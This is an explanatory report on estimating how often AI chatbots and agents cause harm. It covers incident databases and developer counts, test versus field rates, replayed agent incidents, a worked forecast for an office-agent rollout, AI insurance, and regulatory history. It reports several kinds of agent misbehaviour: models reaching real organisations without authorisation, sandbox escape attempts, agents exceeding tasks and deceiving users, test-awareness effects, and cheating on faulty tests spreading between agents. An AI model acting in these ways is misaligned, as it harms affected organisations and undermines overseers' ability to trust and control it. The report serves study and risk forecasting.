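Mengesha and colleagues tested the framework by counting conversations in which a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it, when a US user sought support about it. A search of the AI Incident Database gave a count of two for 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025. Almost all of the increase came from two entries that summarised large numbers of conversations, one of them a statement by OpenAI about users who showed signs of suicidal thoughts. Only six of the 12 matching entries for 2025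 described individual people. The OECD monitor had 77 matches for 2025, but only three cases remained after duplicates and general articles were removed.

The researchers therefore based their main estimate on chatbot use. OpenAI had reported that about 0.15 per cent of its weekly users had conversations with signs of suicidal planning or intent. The researchers applied this share to all US chatbot users and estimated that there were about 4 million such conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. They also inferred from OpenAI's figures that its default model gave an undesired response in about 60 per cent of these conversations until July 2025, 20 per cent in the next two months and 8 per cent for the rest of the year. By this estimate, harmful conversations rose from 2.4 million in 2024 to 4 million in 2025, while their share of relevant conversations fell from 60 to 33 per cent.

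Mengesha and colleagues classified the trend as "mitigating", meaning that each conversation became safer even as total harm grew. When they allowed for uncertainty in their estimates, they gave this category a weight of only 59 per cent, compared with 32 per cent for "unclassifiable" and 10 per cent for "escalating".

The classification relies heavily on OpenAI's assessment of its own models. If other companies' chatbots didn't improve, the true rate fell by less than estimated. Yearly totals also hide changes within the year. On the same assumptions, the rate at the end of 2025 was 8 per cent, so a forecaster who used the yearly figure of 33 per cent for 2026 would start with a rate about four times too high. Undesired responses are also much more common than injuries or deaths, so the 4 million conversations can't be used as a count of either.

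The framework works less well when someone intends harm. Attackers don't disclose how often they try, and failed attempts usually go unreported, so Mengesha and colleagues could not classify the trend in cyberattacks. The same problem will affect estimates of how often attackers turn agents against their users.

### What developers have counted

Developers can search transcripts of their models' actions, but outsiders usually can't see them. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reported on a handful of cases on 16 September 2026. Ten days later, *Scoop* (Mills, 2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of cases.

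These figures are consistent because the larger one includes any step that outside evaluators would consider problematic. Some of these steps were failed attempts, and some happened in tests meant to provoke misbehaviour. Most are not known to have caused real-world harm. Exceptions include an incident in which OpenAI agents put 53 images from ChatGPT users online. Mills also notes that the companies carry out hundreds of thousands of test runs or more. If 5 per cent of 400,000 runs contained a problematic step, those runs alone would account for 20,000 incidents.

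Anthropic has published incident counts with a denominator, which is rare. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI security test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic then searched its own tests for similar events. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds a fourth incident and describes a much wider search that found nothing else as severe.

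Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately allowed internet access. In some runs, Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations.

| Where the events were counted | Events | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| One UK security test with internet access | 9 of 43 runs | 1 in 5 |
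| Anthropic's security tests with possible internet access | 6 of 141,006 runs | 1 in 23,500 |
| Anthropic's wider search of tests, training and other records | 4 incidents in about 481 million transcripts | 1 in 120 million |

The highest rate is about 25 million times the lowest. The tests and models differed, and the last row counts incidents instead of runs, but most of the gap comes from the choice of denominator. The 481 million transcripts include a great many in which the model could not reach a real system. A reader could conclude that such behaviour is routine from the first row alone, or almost impossible from the last.

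A forecaster shouldn't treat every harmful run as independent. In the second row, four of the six runs affected the same organisation because they used the same test scenario. Wang and colleagues report that 700 agents joined the attack at Hugging Face. A forecaster could count that as 700 harmful agents or one incident. They should expect the next such event to involve many agents too.

Anthropic's search also gives some idea of how much harm goes unreported. Anthropic managed to reach two of the three organisations in the first group of incidents, and neither had noticed the intrusion. If Anthropic hadn't looked, a database that relies on the press would have missed both intrusions. Anthropic's first search itself missed the fourth incident, which staff found while collecting transcripts for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

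METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. In 25 of them, the agent both exceeded its task and used some form of deception. Eighteen cases came from METR's own tests, 24 from public documents and two from companies that asked for anonymity. METR found more than 100 cheating solutions in its tests but listed only the most interesting ones. Of the 24 public cases, 21 come from Anthropic's reports on its models, which probably reflects how much Anthropic publishes more than how its models behave.

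The list is therefore useful for learning what agents can do, but METR can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or kept to themselves. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants companies to track incidents systematically and let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones.

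### Why test rates are not field rates

Tests can show large improvements between models. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports on a test in which Anthropic weakened the barriers around the model. Claude Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside its permitted area in 39 per cent of scenarios, and Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1 per cent. This doesn't mean that Mythos 5.2 will do so in 3.1 per cent of customers' tasks.

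The harm rate in real use depends on how often the dangerous situation arises, how often the agent then does the wrong thing, and how often that action gets past the safeguards and hurts someone. This kind of test measures only the second. Suppose one customer task in 10,000 resembles the test, and one wrong action in ten does harm. A model that fails the test 3.1 per cent of the time would cause about three harmful events per 10 million tasks, and one that fails 39 per cent of the time would cause 39. If the situation arose in one task in 100, both numbers would be 100 times higher.

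Testers choose difficult situations because ordinary ones would reveal too few failures. Mills reports that Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape its test environment in 1.5 per cent of runs in experiments where it couldn't complete the task any other way. Companies also switch off safeguards when measuring what a model can do. Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked Claude's behaviour in the cases where it reached real organisations.

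The ratio between two models' rates is more useful than either rate alone, but it also depends on the test. When Anthropic replayed its security incidents with newer models, severely harmful actions fell from 82 per cent to between 31 and 33 per cent, according to Security Affairs' *A New Claude's Sandbox Failure Shows How AI Can Rationalize Real-World Harm*. The rate fell by a factor of about two and a half, compared with thirteen in the other test, although the replay used Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 instead of Mythos 5.2.

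Models can also behave differently when they recognise a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), an outside analysis, examines a set of Anthropic's automated audits. In 43 per cent of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 35 per cent of those for Mythos 5.1, signs inside the model suggested that it treated the situation as a test and let this influence a choice. Anthropic gave little indication of whether this made the model behave better or worse.

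A model that expects scrutiny may act more carefully, which would make the rate of harm in tests too low. Believing it is in a test could also make the rate too high. In Anthropic's security incidents, the models did harm partly because they mistook real systems for part of an exercise. Anthropic still regarded the incidents as a warning about its models, and its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 raised the estimated risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after the incidents.

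### Replaying real incidents

Wang and colleagues at Texas A&M University tried to find out what causes agents' mistakes by recreating reported incidents. Their system, ROGUE-AI, builds two offline copies of the situation described in a report. The first contains the hazard blamed in the report, and the second is a control that is identical except that it lacks the hazard. Current models then attempt the same task in both copies, and a program checks whether any harm occurred.

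The report blamed the Replit deletion on a database that the agent's development work shared with the live site. In the first copy, running the software's routine tests wiped the live data, while in the control the tests used a temporary database. Models destroyed the data in about half of the sessions with the first copy and in none of the 15 control sessions, which supports the report's explanation.

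The team built 108 such replications of 96 incidents. Five current models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek caused the reported harm in 18 to 33 per cent of sessions with the hazard, compared with at most 1 per cent of control sessions. Differences between the replications explained 75 per cent of the variation in how often harm occurred, while differences between the models explained only 2 per cent. All five models caused harm in 18 replications, and none did in 51.

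The 2 per cent figure probably understates how much the choice of model matters, because all five models were recent. Older or weaker models repeated 23 of the incidents that none of the five had repeated. Claude Sonnet 5.5, tested separately, caused harm in 12 per cent of sessions across 63 replications, compared with 15 to 35 per cent for the five. Choosing the right model may therefore halve the harm, but changing the agent's surroundings can nearly eliminate it.

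In the replications the five models most often got wrong, a warning that named the hazard and its consequence reduced harm for all of them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caused harm in one of 40 sessions with the warning. With a neutral note of the same length, the five models still caused harm in 83 to 98 per cent of sessions. Requiring a simulated user to confirm actions prevented all harm in the sessions where the team tried it, but one model completed only 7 of 27 tasks under that requirement.

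The team's headline result is that it reproduced 89 per cent of its replications, but the five current models reproduced 57 of the 108, or 53 per cent, at the first attempt. The other successful replications needed older models, more time or details missing from the original reports. The replications also use simulated surroundings. When the team ran ten of the destructive incidents in two commercial coding products, both products repeated only one of them.

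### The unit of exposure for agents

The 18 to 33 per cent is not a field rate either, because every one of those sessions contained a hazard that had already caused trouble somewhere. It supports the case for counting only tasks in which the agent has access to live systems, and adds the condition that the task must also expose the agent to a hazard. Suppose an agent causes harm in 25 per cent of tasks that meet both conditions. At a company where one task in 1,000 meets them, the agent would cause harm 250 times per million tasks, compared with 2.5 times at a company where only one in 100,000 does.

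No public database records this kind of exposure, but a company can estimate it before a launch. Staff could examine a random sample of 2,000 planned tasks and count those in which the agent could delete live data, send money or disclose private files by mistake. If they found four, the share would be 0.2 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval from about 0.05 to 0.5 per cent. They would probably miss some hazards, because a shared database or an amount in the wrong unit looks as ordinary to people as to agents.

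## Producing and updating a forecast for an agent rollout

Suppose a company plans to use an office agent for 100 million customer tasks in a year. In a pilot of 50,000 tasks, the agent caused no serious data loss. The company wants to know how many serious data losses to expect over the year, and whether anyone might die.

### Fixing the event, the unit and the period

The company first has to define what it will count. Here the event is an irreversible loss of data that costs one customer more than $10,000, the unit is one task as the customer assigned it, and the period is the 12 months after launch. If one faulty command wipes the data of 20 customers, that counts as 20 events with a single cause. The company should write this down before it looks at any results, or staff could decide afterwards that an awkward case doesn't count.

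The pilot also has to resemble the rollout. In particular, the calculation below assumes that the agent had access to live data in the same share of pilot tasks as it will after launch.

A company unsure which events to forecast can look for past incidents with similar products. *RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) presents a tool that ranks 2,034 recorded incidents by their relevance to a new product. The tool can help the company list events, but it can't supply their rates because it has no exposure data.

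### From a clean pilot to a range

The forecast starts from a weak prior equivalent to half a loss in 10,000 tasks (a gamma distribution with a shape of 0.5 and an exposure of 10,000). In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) also added half an event to their counts at OpenAI, so that a count of zero would not produce a rate of zero.

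1. Before the pilot, the expected rate is 0.5 / 10,000, or 50 losses per million tasks.
2. The pilot adds no losses and 50,000 tasks, so the shape stays at 0.5 and the exposure rises to 60,000.
3. The new expected rate is 0.5 / 60,000, or 8.3 per million. Over 100 million tasks, that is about 830 losses.
4. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the updated distribution are 0.008 and 42 per million. The 95 per cent range for the year is therefore roughly 1 to 4,200 losses.

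(In most spreadsheets, GAMMA.INV(0.975, 0.5, 1/60000) gives the upper percentile.)

The median is about 380 losses, less than half the mean, because a small chance of a very high rate pulls the mean up. The company can repeat the calculation with other priors to see how much the result depends on this choice.

| Prior | Expected losses before the pilot | Expected losses after it | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
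| 0.5 losses in 10,000 tasks | 5,000 | 830 | 1 to 4,200 |
| 0.5 losses in no tasks | undefined | 1,000 | 1 to 5,000 |
| 1 loss in 10,000 tasks | 10,000 | 1,700 | 42 to 6,100 |
| 0.1 losses in 10,000 tasks | 1,000 | 170 | 0 to 1,600 |
| 0.5 losses in 1 million tasks | 50 | 48 | 0 to 240 |

When the pilot has no losses, the expected number is proportional to the prior's shape, which the forecaster chose. The lower end of the range also comes almost entirely from the prior. The upper end is better founded, since the first three priors put it between 4,200 and 6,100, and the rule of three, which uses no prior, gives 6,000. The last prior produces a much lower figure only because it has 20 times the pilot's exposure, so the pilot hardly changes it. Such a prior is justified only with a long record from a very similar agent.

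The company can therefore defend the statement "probably fewer than about 6,000 losses", but the figure of 830 comes mostly from its starting assumption. If it needs a single figure for a budget, it should publish that assumption alongside the figure.

A pilot with no accidents may still help to forecast harm. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated how likely each test request was to produce a harmful answer, even when the model had not yet given one. They fitted a line to the ten highest estimates and extended it to predict how risky the worst request would be in a much larger set. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86 per cent of their misuse forecasts were correct to within a factor of ten. The office company could rerun its riskiest pilot tasks hundreds of times on copies of the data and extrapolate in the same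 way.

The method assumes that later tasks come from the same mix as the test tasks. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) notes that such forecasts tend to be too low when real use includes a rare kind of input missing from the test. For this company, that might be a folder the agent is tidying that contains a customer's only backup.

### Attempting the same for deaths

For deaths, the pilot is almost worthless. Nobody died in 50,000 tasks, but the rule of three excludes only rates that would mean more than 6,000 deaths a year. The company would have to borrow a rate from older machines and multiply four numbers:

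expected deaths = tasks × share that could endanger a person × hours per such task × deaths per hour

Suppose a task that could endanger someone takes the agent six minutes. The rates already calculated for older machines are 0.15 deaths per million hours for Waymo's cars, 1.4 for surgical robots with a reported malfunction, and about 1.1 for factory robots (counting only the hours people spend within reach).

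| Share of tasks that could endanger a person | Deaths at Waymo's rate | Deaths at the factory robots' rate | Deaths at the surgical robots' rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0.15 | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.0015 | 0.011 | 0.014 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.000015 | 0.00011 | 0.00014 |

The result varies about ninefold with the choice of machine and 10,000-fold with the choice of share. Even if the forecaster added Uber's test cars and the Therac-25, the machines' rates would differ only about 200-fold. The result therefore depends mostly on the share, which none of the older records include.

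The company can roughly measure that share. If staff examined 2,000 planned tasks and found none that could endanger anyone, the share would probably be below 1 in 670. At the surgical robots' rate, the company could expect at most 0.02 deaths in the year. But that figure holds only if six minutes of a risky office task are as deadly as six minutes of robotic surgery, and there is no evidence that they are.

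The company should decline to give a number for deaths if plausible values for the share span more than a factor of 100, the limit that Mengesha and colleagues set for their own estimates. It should also decline if the agent could cause a death only in a way that the older machines could not, such as by delaying someone's benefits. It can still list the ways the agent could cause a death and the permissions that make each one possible. Because a large share of a hospital scheduling agent's tasks affect patients, the error record of the human schedulers would be a better starting point for that agent than any robot's record.

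### Failures that come in clusters

The calculation for data loss assumed that losses happen independently. If they cluster, the counts vary more than the Poisson model predicts (overdispersion), and a pilot with no losses is weaker evidence that the loss rate is low.

Suppose the true rate would produce an average of three losses in the pilot's 50,000 tasks. If the losses are independent, the pilot has a 5 per cent chance of having none. If each fault instead destroys the data of 20 customers, the pilot will contain an average of 0.15 faults and have an 86 per cent chance of no losses. The rule of three then applies to faults rather than losses, so the upper limit for the year rises from 6,000 losses to 120,000.

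There is some evidence that agents' mistakes cluster. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) tested whether recent incidents help predict the next ones. It used a Hawkes model, in which each incident raises the rate of later incidents above a baseline by an amount that fades with time. If each incident leads to half of another on average, the expected total is twice what the baseline alone would produce (1 + ½ + ¼ and so on). Over a long period, the variance is four times that of a Poisson model with the same average.

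The researchers' first dataset came from coding agents' work on five software projects. They fitted the Hawkes model to some sessions and tested it on 78 others, which contained 52 incidents such as false statements about the project or invalid actions. Each model's score was the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. The Hawkes model beat a model without incident history by 10.0 units, with a 90 per cent interval from 3.0 to 17.6. Averaged over the 52 incidents, this is equivalent to giving each one about 20 per cent more probability. The model with history also scored better on a second dataset, which had 270 failures in 9,017 decisions.

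Yan and colleagues call these analyses exploratory. Their incident labels are provisional, and they had tried other specifications before settling on the larger test. Better prediction also doesn't show that one mistake causes another, since a confusing project could produce several separate mistakes in a row. Under either explanation, supervisors have a reason to check more closely after an incident, and forecasters have a reason to count affected sessions as well as incidents.

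*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) provides experimental evidence that bad behaviour can spread between agents. Vaid gave agents programming problems with a faulty test that they could pass only by cheating, which their instructions forbade. Seven per cent of agents cheated when working alone, and 94 per cent did after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest.

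Catching cheating did not reliably prevent more of it. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of 172 agents who saw a cheat in the record then cheated themselves. Warnings from honest agents worked better, keeping cheating in the networks to 12 per cent after three rounds, compared with 30 per cent without warnings.

The results differ greatly by model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and cheating on a test harms nobody directly, so a company can't use the percentages to forecast data loss. But a company whose pilot agents work alone can't assume the same failure rate when thousands of them share records, so the pilot should use the same team arrangement as the rollout.

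A shared fault also limits how much a large customer base can smooth out losses. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, give a formula for this. If a shared failure happens with probability q, then as the number of customers grows, the variance of the average loss per customer approaches

q × (1 − q) × (average loss in a shared failure − average loss otherwise)²

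Suppose customers lose an average of $1,000 in an ordinary year, but a shared failure with a 2 per cent chance would cost them $50,000 each. The expected loss is $1,980 per customer, and the standard deviation of the average loss per customer is about $6,900, no matter how many customers there are. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 80 per cent of deployments depend on three model providers, so such a failure could affect many companies at once.

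### Existing forecasts and insurers' prices

The company might hope to use an existing forecast. A projection from January 2026, which began at a forecasting hackathon, estimated that the yearly number of recorded AI incidents would be 6 to 11 times higher by 2030. It extended the trend in the AI Incident Database with a Poisson regression that allowed for faster growth since 2021. In tests on 2022 to 2024, the model did not always beat a simple average of recent years, but it did much better in 2024, when incidents surged.

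This is a forecast of reports, so growing use of AI could produce the whole increase even if the harm rate stayed the same. Reporting habits also affect the count, since one person compiled about half of the database's reports. The projection could help the database's staff plan their workload, but the office company can't use it to get a harm rate for its 100 million tasks.

Forecasting questions about deaths have a different weakness, which is that they can include harms unrelated to office agents. Manifold's *Will AI be blamed for ≥1,000 deaths by end of 2035?* stood at 73 per cent in early 2026, though people had bet very little of the site's play money on it, and very little of that figure concerns office agents. The question covers weapons, and one person who bet on "yes" cited their use in Ukraine. Its creator also ruled that deaths from a fleet of self-driving cars count cumulatively,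 even if the cars are safer than human drivers. At Waymo's rate of 0.7 deaths per 100 million miles, a fleet would be involved in 1,000 deaths after about 143 billion miles, so the forecast depends partly on how far such fleets drive and how many of those deaths people blame on the AI.

No expert panel appears to have published a harm rate per agent task. Insurers have a stronger incentive to estimate one because they lose money when they get it wrong. Several now sell cover. Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026) reports a policy for businesses whose agents act on their behalf. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* reports that such policies have limits of $2 million to $50 million and yearly premiums from a few hundred dollars to several hundred thousand.

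A premium doesn't show the harm rate, however. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage* describes technology policies with AI cover added, which insurers price by revenue, headcount, industry and earlier claims without assessing the model's behaviour. Suppose a business pays $500 a year for $2 million of cover. If the insurer expects to break even, the annual chance of a full loss should be no more than 1 in 4,000, but the $500 may simply be what a software firm of that size pays.

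Insurers lack the data to do much better. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) attributes this to a shortage of past claims. Xu and colleagues found no history of settled claims for agents, so they had to test their pricing method largely on simulated customers. In that simulation, charging every customer of a product the same price made low-risk customers overpay by $17,000 to $20,000 per episode, while financial firms paid up to $55,000 too little. These amounts depend on the researchers' assumptions about losses. The office company should still split its forecast by type of customer, since the same mistaken command can cause no loss for one customer and a very large loss for another.

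Trout and colleagues doubt that waiting for claims will solve the problem. The length of tasks that agents can complete is doubling about every four months, so loss records soon go out of date. They suggest using test scores in pricing. Trout works for a company that insures AI agents. Insurance Thought Leadership objects that a score changes with the test, the evaluator, the model version and the business. Nobody has yet shown publicly that agents with better scores have fewer claims.

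Insurers worry most about one fault causing many claims at once. Claims Journal reports that some are discussing exclusions for such events. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 55 threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, and calls reliance on a few models the clearest new obstacle to insuring AI. For the office company, 830 losses would cost at least $8.3 million, and 4,200 would cost at least $42 million, close to the highest coverage limit that PYMNTS reports. If those losses came from a fault in the underlying model, the company's policy might not cover any of them.

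### Releasing in stages

No outside source can narrow the range much, so the company has to get the evidence from its own rollout. It can release the agent in stages, each large enough for the company to detect the harm rate that matters for the next decision.

| Stage | Tasks | Rate that a clean stage would rule out | Losses in this stage if the rate equals the previous limit |
|---|---|---|---|
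| Pilot | 50,000 | Above 60 per million | – |
| Second | 500,000 | Above 6 per million | 30 |
| Third | 5 million | Above 0.6 per million | 30 |
| Rest of the year | 94 million | Above 0.03 per million | 57 |

If the company can tolerate 100 losses a year, or one per million tasks, it needs 3 million clean tasks before it opens the agent to everyone. The second stage is too small to support that decision. The last column shows the risk of growing quickly. After a clean stage, a stage g times as large could cause 3 × g losses, which is 30 for a tenfold step and nine for a threefold step.

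The company must also set the size of each stage in advance. If the true rate were 60 losses per million tasks, each run of 50,000 tasks would have a 5 per cent chance of having no losses. A team that restarted the count after every loss would have a better than even chance of a run with no losses within 14 attempts.

If the second stage produces two losses with separate causes, the shape rises to 2.5 and the exposure to 560,000 tasks. The forecast becomes about 450 losses per 100 million tasks, with a range from 74 to 1,150. The top of that range is about 15 times the bottom, compared with about 5,000 times after the pilot. The prior also matters much less. Starting with one loss in 10,000 tasks instead of half a loss would raise the new forecast only to 540.

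Stages also reveal kinds of failure that nobody had thought to count. The Good–Turing method estimates the chance that the next task will reveal a new type of failure by dividing the number of types seen exactly once by the number of tasks. If 40 types have each appeared once in 5,000 tasks, this chance is about 0.8 per cent. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) presents an upper limit for this chance that remains valid however often the company checks it. In trials based on about 5,000 recorded coding sessions, the paper's method needed an average of 3,045 sessions to show that the chance of a new type was below 10 per cent.

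That is a lot of testing for a modest assurance, although the researchers counted 538 types of failure, far more than the company would treat as serious. The limit also doesn't account for severity, so a new way of misnaming a file counts as much as a new way of deleting a payroll. It is most useful for deciding when a pilot has stopped revealing new types of failure.

### Revising and scoring the forecast

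The company should decide before launch what will make it pause. One trigger could be two losses with the same cause within a day, because such failures can multiply before a monthly review. Another could be a single loss above $1 million. A third could be the total number of losses. The forecast after the pilot allowed for up to about 21 losses in 500,000 tasks, so a higher number would mean that something in the forecast was wrong. A company that tolerates only one loss per million tasks would want to stop long before that.

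When the model changes, the forecaster can keep part of the old record by multiplying both the shape and the exposure by a credibility weight. With a weight of 0.2, the record of 2.5 losses in 560,000 tasks becomes 0.5 in 112,000. The forecast stays at about 450 losses, but the range widens from 74–1,150 to roughly 0–2,200. The forecaster also needs a new estimate when the agent gets new permissions, even if the model stays the same.

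Williams and colleagues estimated how often a new model would misbehave before its release. They took users' conversations with an older OpenAI model, removed everything after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. An automated grader then counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, they counted the same behaviours in real use. Predictions were generally within a factor of two to five of the observed rates. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was in predicting how often the model would use its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 and found 35.2, a factor of 21.

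These were mostly chat conversations, and few of the behaviours would have injured anyone or destroyed data. The method is also likely to miss rare failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has less than a 10 per cent chance of appearing in a simulation of a million. For agents, the simulation also has to imitate the results of tool calls, because letting an untested model act on live systems could cause the harm the simulation is meant to predict.

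Misbehaviour rates can drift even without a new model. Williams and colleagues found that they typically varied more while a single model was in use than from one model to the next, although the largest changes came with new models. Changes to the models' instructions may explain part of the drift. A company should therefore update its forecast on a fixed schedule as well as after each release.

It should also keep and score every old forecast. If it has made 20 forecasts with 95 per cent ranges, about one result should fall outside its range. Four or more misses would happen by chance less than 2 per cent of the time, and would suggest that the ranges are too narrow. But very wide ranges can pass this check, since a range from 1 to 4,200 will rarely miss. The logarithmic score that Yan and colleagues used also penalises forecasts that spread probability too widely.

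Comparing the forecast's score with a simple rule's score shows whether the extra work was worthwhile. Williams and colleagues compared their predictions for GPT-5.4 with the assumption that nothing would change from the previous model. The simulation was more accurate for 11 of the 20 behaviours but no better on average. Among the 11 behaviours whose rates had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it was more accurate for eight. The office company may likewise find it hard to improve on last quarter's harm rate as a forecast until it changes the agent.

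## Using incident data to write safety rules

A company can pause its own agent as soon as losses look too high, but a regulator has to decide for every company at once, usually using incident reports those companies wrote. Lawmakers have faced this problem with medical devices, factory robots and self-driving cars. They sometimes acted after a few deaths and sometimes waited for a scandal despite having years of data. Their rules also changed how often the machines hurt people, which affects any forecast based on the old records.

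### Two device scandals and two laws

Before 1976, American companies could sell most medical devices without showing that they were safe, and had no general duty to report injuries. In 1970, a government committee led by cardiologist Theodore Cooper searched ten years of medical literature and found about 10,000 injuries linked to devices, including 731 deaths. Heart valves accounted for 512 of the deaths, and intrauterine contraceptive devices for about 8,000 of the injuries. The committee didn't know how many people used each device, so it couldn't calculate rates. It recommended sorting devices by risk and reviewing the riskiest before sale.

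Congress took nearly six years to pass such a law. In the meantime, the drug company A.H. Robins began selling the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device, in January 1971. About 2.2 million American women used it. The device's string was a sheath around many fine strands, and bacteria could travel up between the strands into the womb. Some women who became pregnant with the device in place died of infections. Robins stopped US sales in June 1974 at the FDA's request, and President Ford signed the Medical Device Amendments in May 1976. The law largely followed the committee's recommendations, but the timing suggests that it passed more because of public alarm than because of the committee's figures.

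A trial probably would not have revealed the deaths among users of the Dalkon Shield, an intrauterine device. Robins promoted it with a study of 640 women followed for less than six months on average. Later counts put the American deaths at about 20, or one for every 110,000 users. By the rule of three, researchers would have needed about 330,000 users without a death to rule out a rate that high. Inspecting the device's string was much quicker, and in 1971 a quality-control supervisor warned that it could draw up fluid.

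The FDA did not require manufacturers to report deaths and injuries until 1984. By then surgeons were implanting the Björk-Shiley convexo-concave heart valve, which the FDA had approved in 1979 even though a strut had broken in one trial patient's valve. When a strut broke, the disc that controlled blood flow came loose, and most of the patients died. Shiley, the manufacturer, withdrew the valve in 1986, after surgeons had implanted about 86,000 worldwide. A congressional committee published a critical report in early 1990, when about 250 deaths were known.

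That is one death for every 340 valves, but the true rate was probably higher. These patients already had heart disease, so without an autopsy a doctor could easily blame the disease for a sudden death.

The Safe Medical Devices Act of 1990 required hospitals to report deaths and manufacturers to track patients with certain implants. Again the data came years before the law. Government auditors had reported in 1986 that few hospital device problems reached the FDA. Tracking implants also let manufacturers count the patients living with each model. The FDA's adverse-event database lacks this measure of exposure.

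### Robot standards after a handful of deaths

Rules for factory robots came sooner and were based on much less data. Japan added robots to its workplace safety rules in 1983, two years after Kenji Urada's death. In December 1984, five months after the die-cast operator died, NIOSH issued a national alert. It recommended fences with gates that stop the robot when someone opens them, more space around the robot, and better training. An industry association published R15.06, the first US robot safety standard, in 1986. Employers had to report fatal accidents to the federal government, but the records had no code for robots, so nobody could have reliably counted the deaths involving them.

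The committees could write rules without a death rate because the known deaths were so alike. A worker entered the robot's work area to deal with a problem, and the robot moved. A fence with a safety gate addresses this hazard whether robots kill one person or 100 people per million robot-years. A death rate would still have helped employers decide how much to spend on fences.

The international robot safety standard, ISO 10218, first appeared in 1992. Its 2025 revision covers robots that work beside people and limits how hard they may press on someone. To help set these limits without waiting for workers to be injured, researchers in Germany pressed on 29 points on the bodies of 100 volunteers until it began to hurt. The revision also covers cyberattacks that could make a robot unsafe, a danger that rule writers could not have found in factory accident records from the 1980s.

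### The crash-reporting order of 2021

For self-driving cars, the US government required crash reports before it had any national rules on how the cars should drive. The requirement came three years after the Uber death. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) already collected some accident reports from manufacturers, but according to NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*, these were of little use because they arrived quarterly, covered deaths only when someone had made a claim or alleged a defect, and did not identify vehicles with automated systems. Companies that operated self-driving cars but did not make them didn't have to report.

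NHTSA issued its Standing General Order on 29 June 2021. The next day, the White House budget office granted its request for emergency approval to collect the data (NHTSA, 2021). The agency acted because it lacked data, without first showing that the cars crashed unusually often.

The current version is NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025). It applies if the automated system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before a crash, so a system handing back control just before impact doesn't exempt the company from reporting. The order sets different reporting thresholds for automated driving systems, which do all the driving, and driver assistance systems, which need an attentive human.

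| What happened in the crash | Automated driving | Driver assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment, airbag deployment, or a pedestrian or cyclist struck | Within five days | Within five days |
| A vehicle towed away | Within five days | Not by itself |
| Other damage likely to exceed $1,000 | Monthly | No |
| Smaller damage, if the car hit something or was the only vehicle involved | Monthly | No |

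A company must report as soon as it hears an allegation, even if it has not verified the claim. Late or untruthful reports can bring fines of up to $27,874 a day for each violation, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

The 2025 amendment lengthened the one-day deadline for reporting the most serious crashes. NHTSA says its staff often didn't follow up for several days, and that the one-day deadline forced companies to keep people on call at weekends. The amendment also ended duplicate reports and reports for months without a crash. NHTSA now estimates that companies spend a total of 19,208 hours a year on compliance, down from 31,319.

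The amendment also added the $1,000 threshold. Earlier versions covered every crash of an automated driving system that damaged anything, so the number of reports could have fallen after June 2025 without any change in safety. A forecaster who compares reports from before and after the amendment should count only crashes that were covered in both periods.

The largest gap in NHTSA's crash-reporting order is the lack of exposure data. The agency's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* states that companies need not report how many vehicles they operate or how far those vehicles drive. It also warns that a manufacturer whose cars send back detailed data may report more crashes because it learns of more of them.

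Crash reports can reveal a defect even when they don't include mileage. In May 2026, NHTSA opened an investigation into Avride, a company testing self-driving cars in Texas. According to Inside Global Tech (2026), NHTSA staff had reviewed videos and the company's crash reports and found that the cars repeatedly had trouble changing lanes and responding to other vehicles and to stationary objects that partly blocked the lane. Several crashes of the same kind are a good reason to examine the software, no matter how many miles the cars have driven.

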